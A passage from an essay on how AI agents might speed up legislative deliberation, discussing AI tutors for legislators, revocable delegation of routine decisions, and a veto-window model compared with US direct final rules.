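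It is harder to judge how much AI could shorten the time people need to think. An AI tutor could answer a legislator's questions about a treaty overnight, which might replace weeks of briefings. Talking to voters to find out what they will tolerate would take longer. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. If legislators accept a compromise partly because they have come to trust the people on the other side, AI agents that negotiate for them will not give them that reason.

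Still, people can consent to decisions without thinking through each one. Voters already let representatives decide for them, and legislatures let agencies fill in the details of laws. Enow proposes letting experts decide quickly within limits that legislators set. This could extend to AI agents for routine matters, as long as the legislature could take the power back.

Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise between an advisor and a delegate, in which the AI system acts unless the person vetoes its decision within a set time. US agencies' direct final rules already work much the same way. AI agents could prepare many more such rules and check in advance whether anyone was likely to object. But the truck makers would object to the brake rule on the first day, so the department would have to go back to the ordinary procedure.
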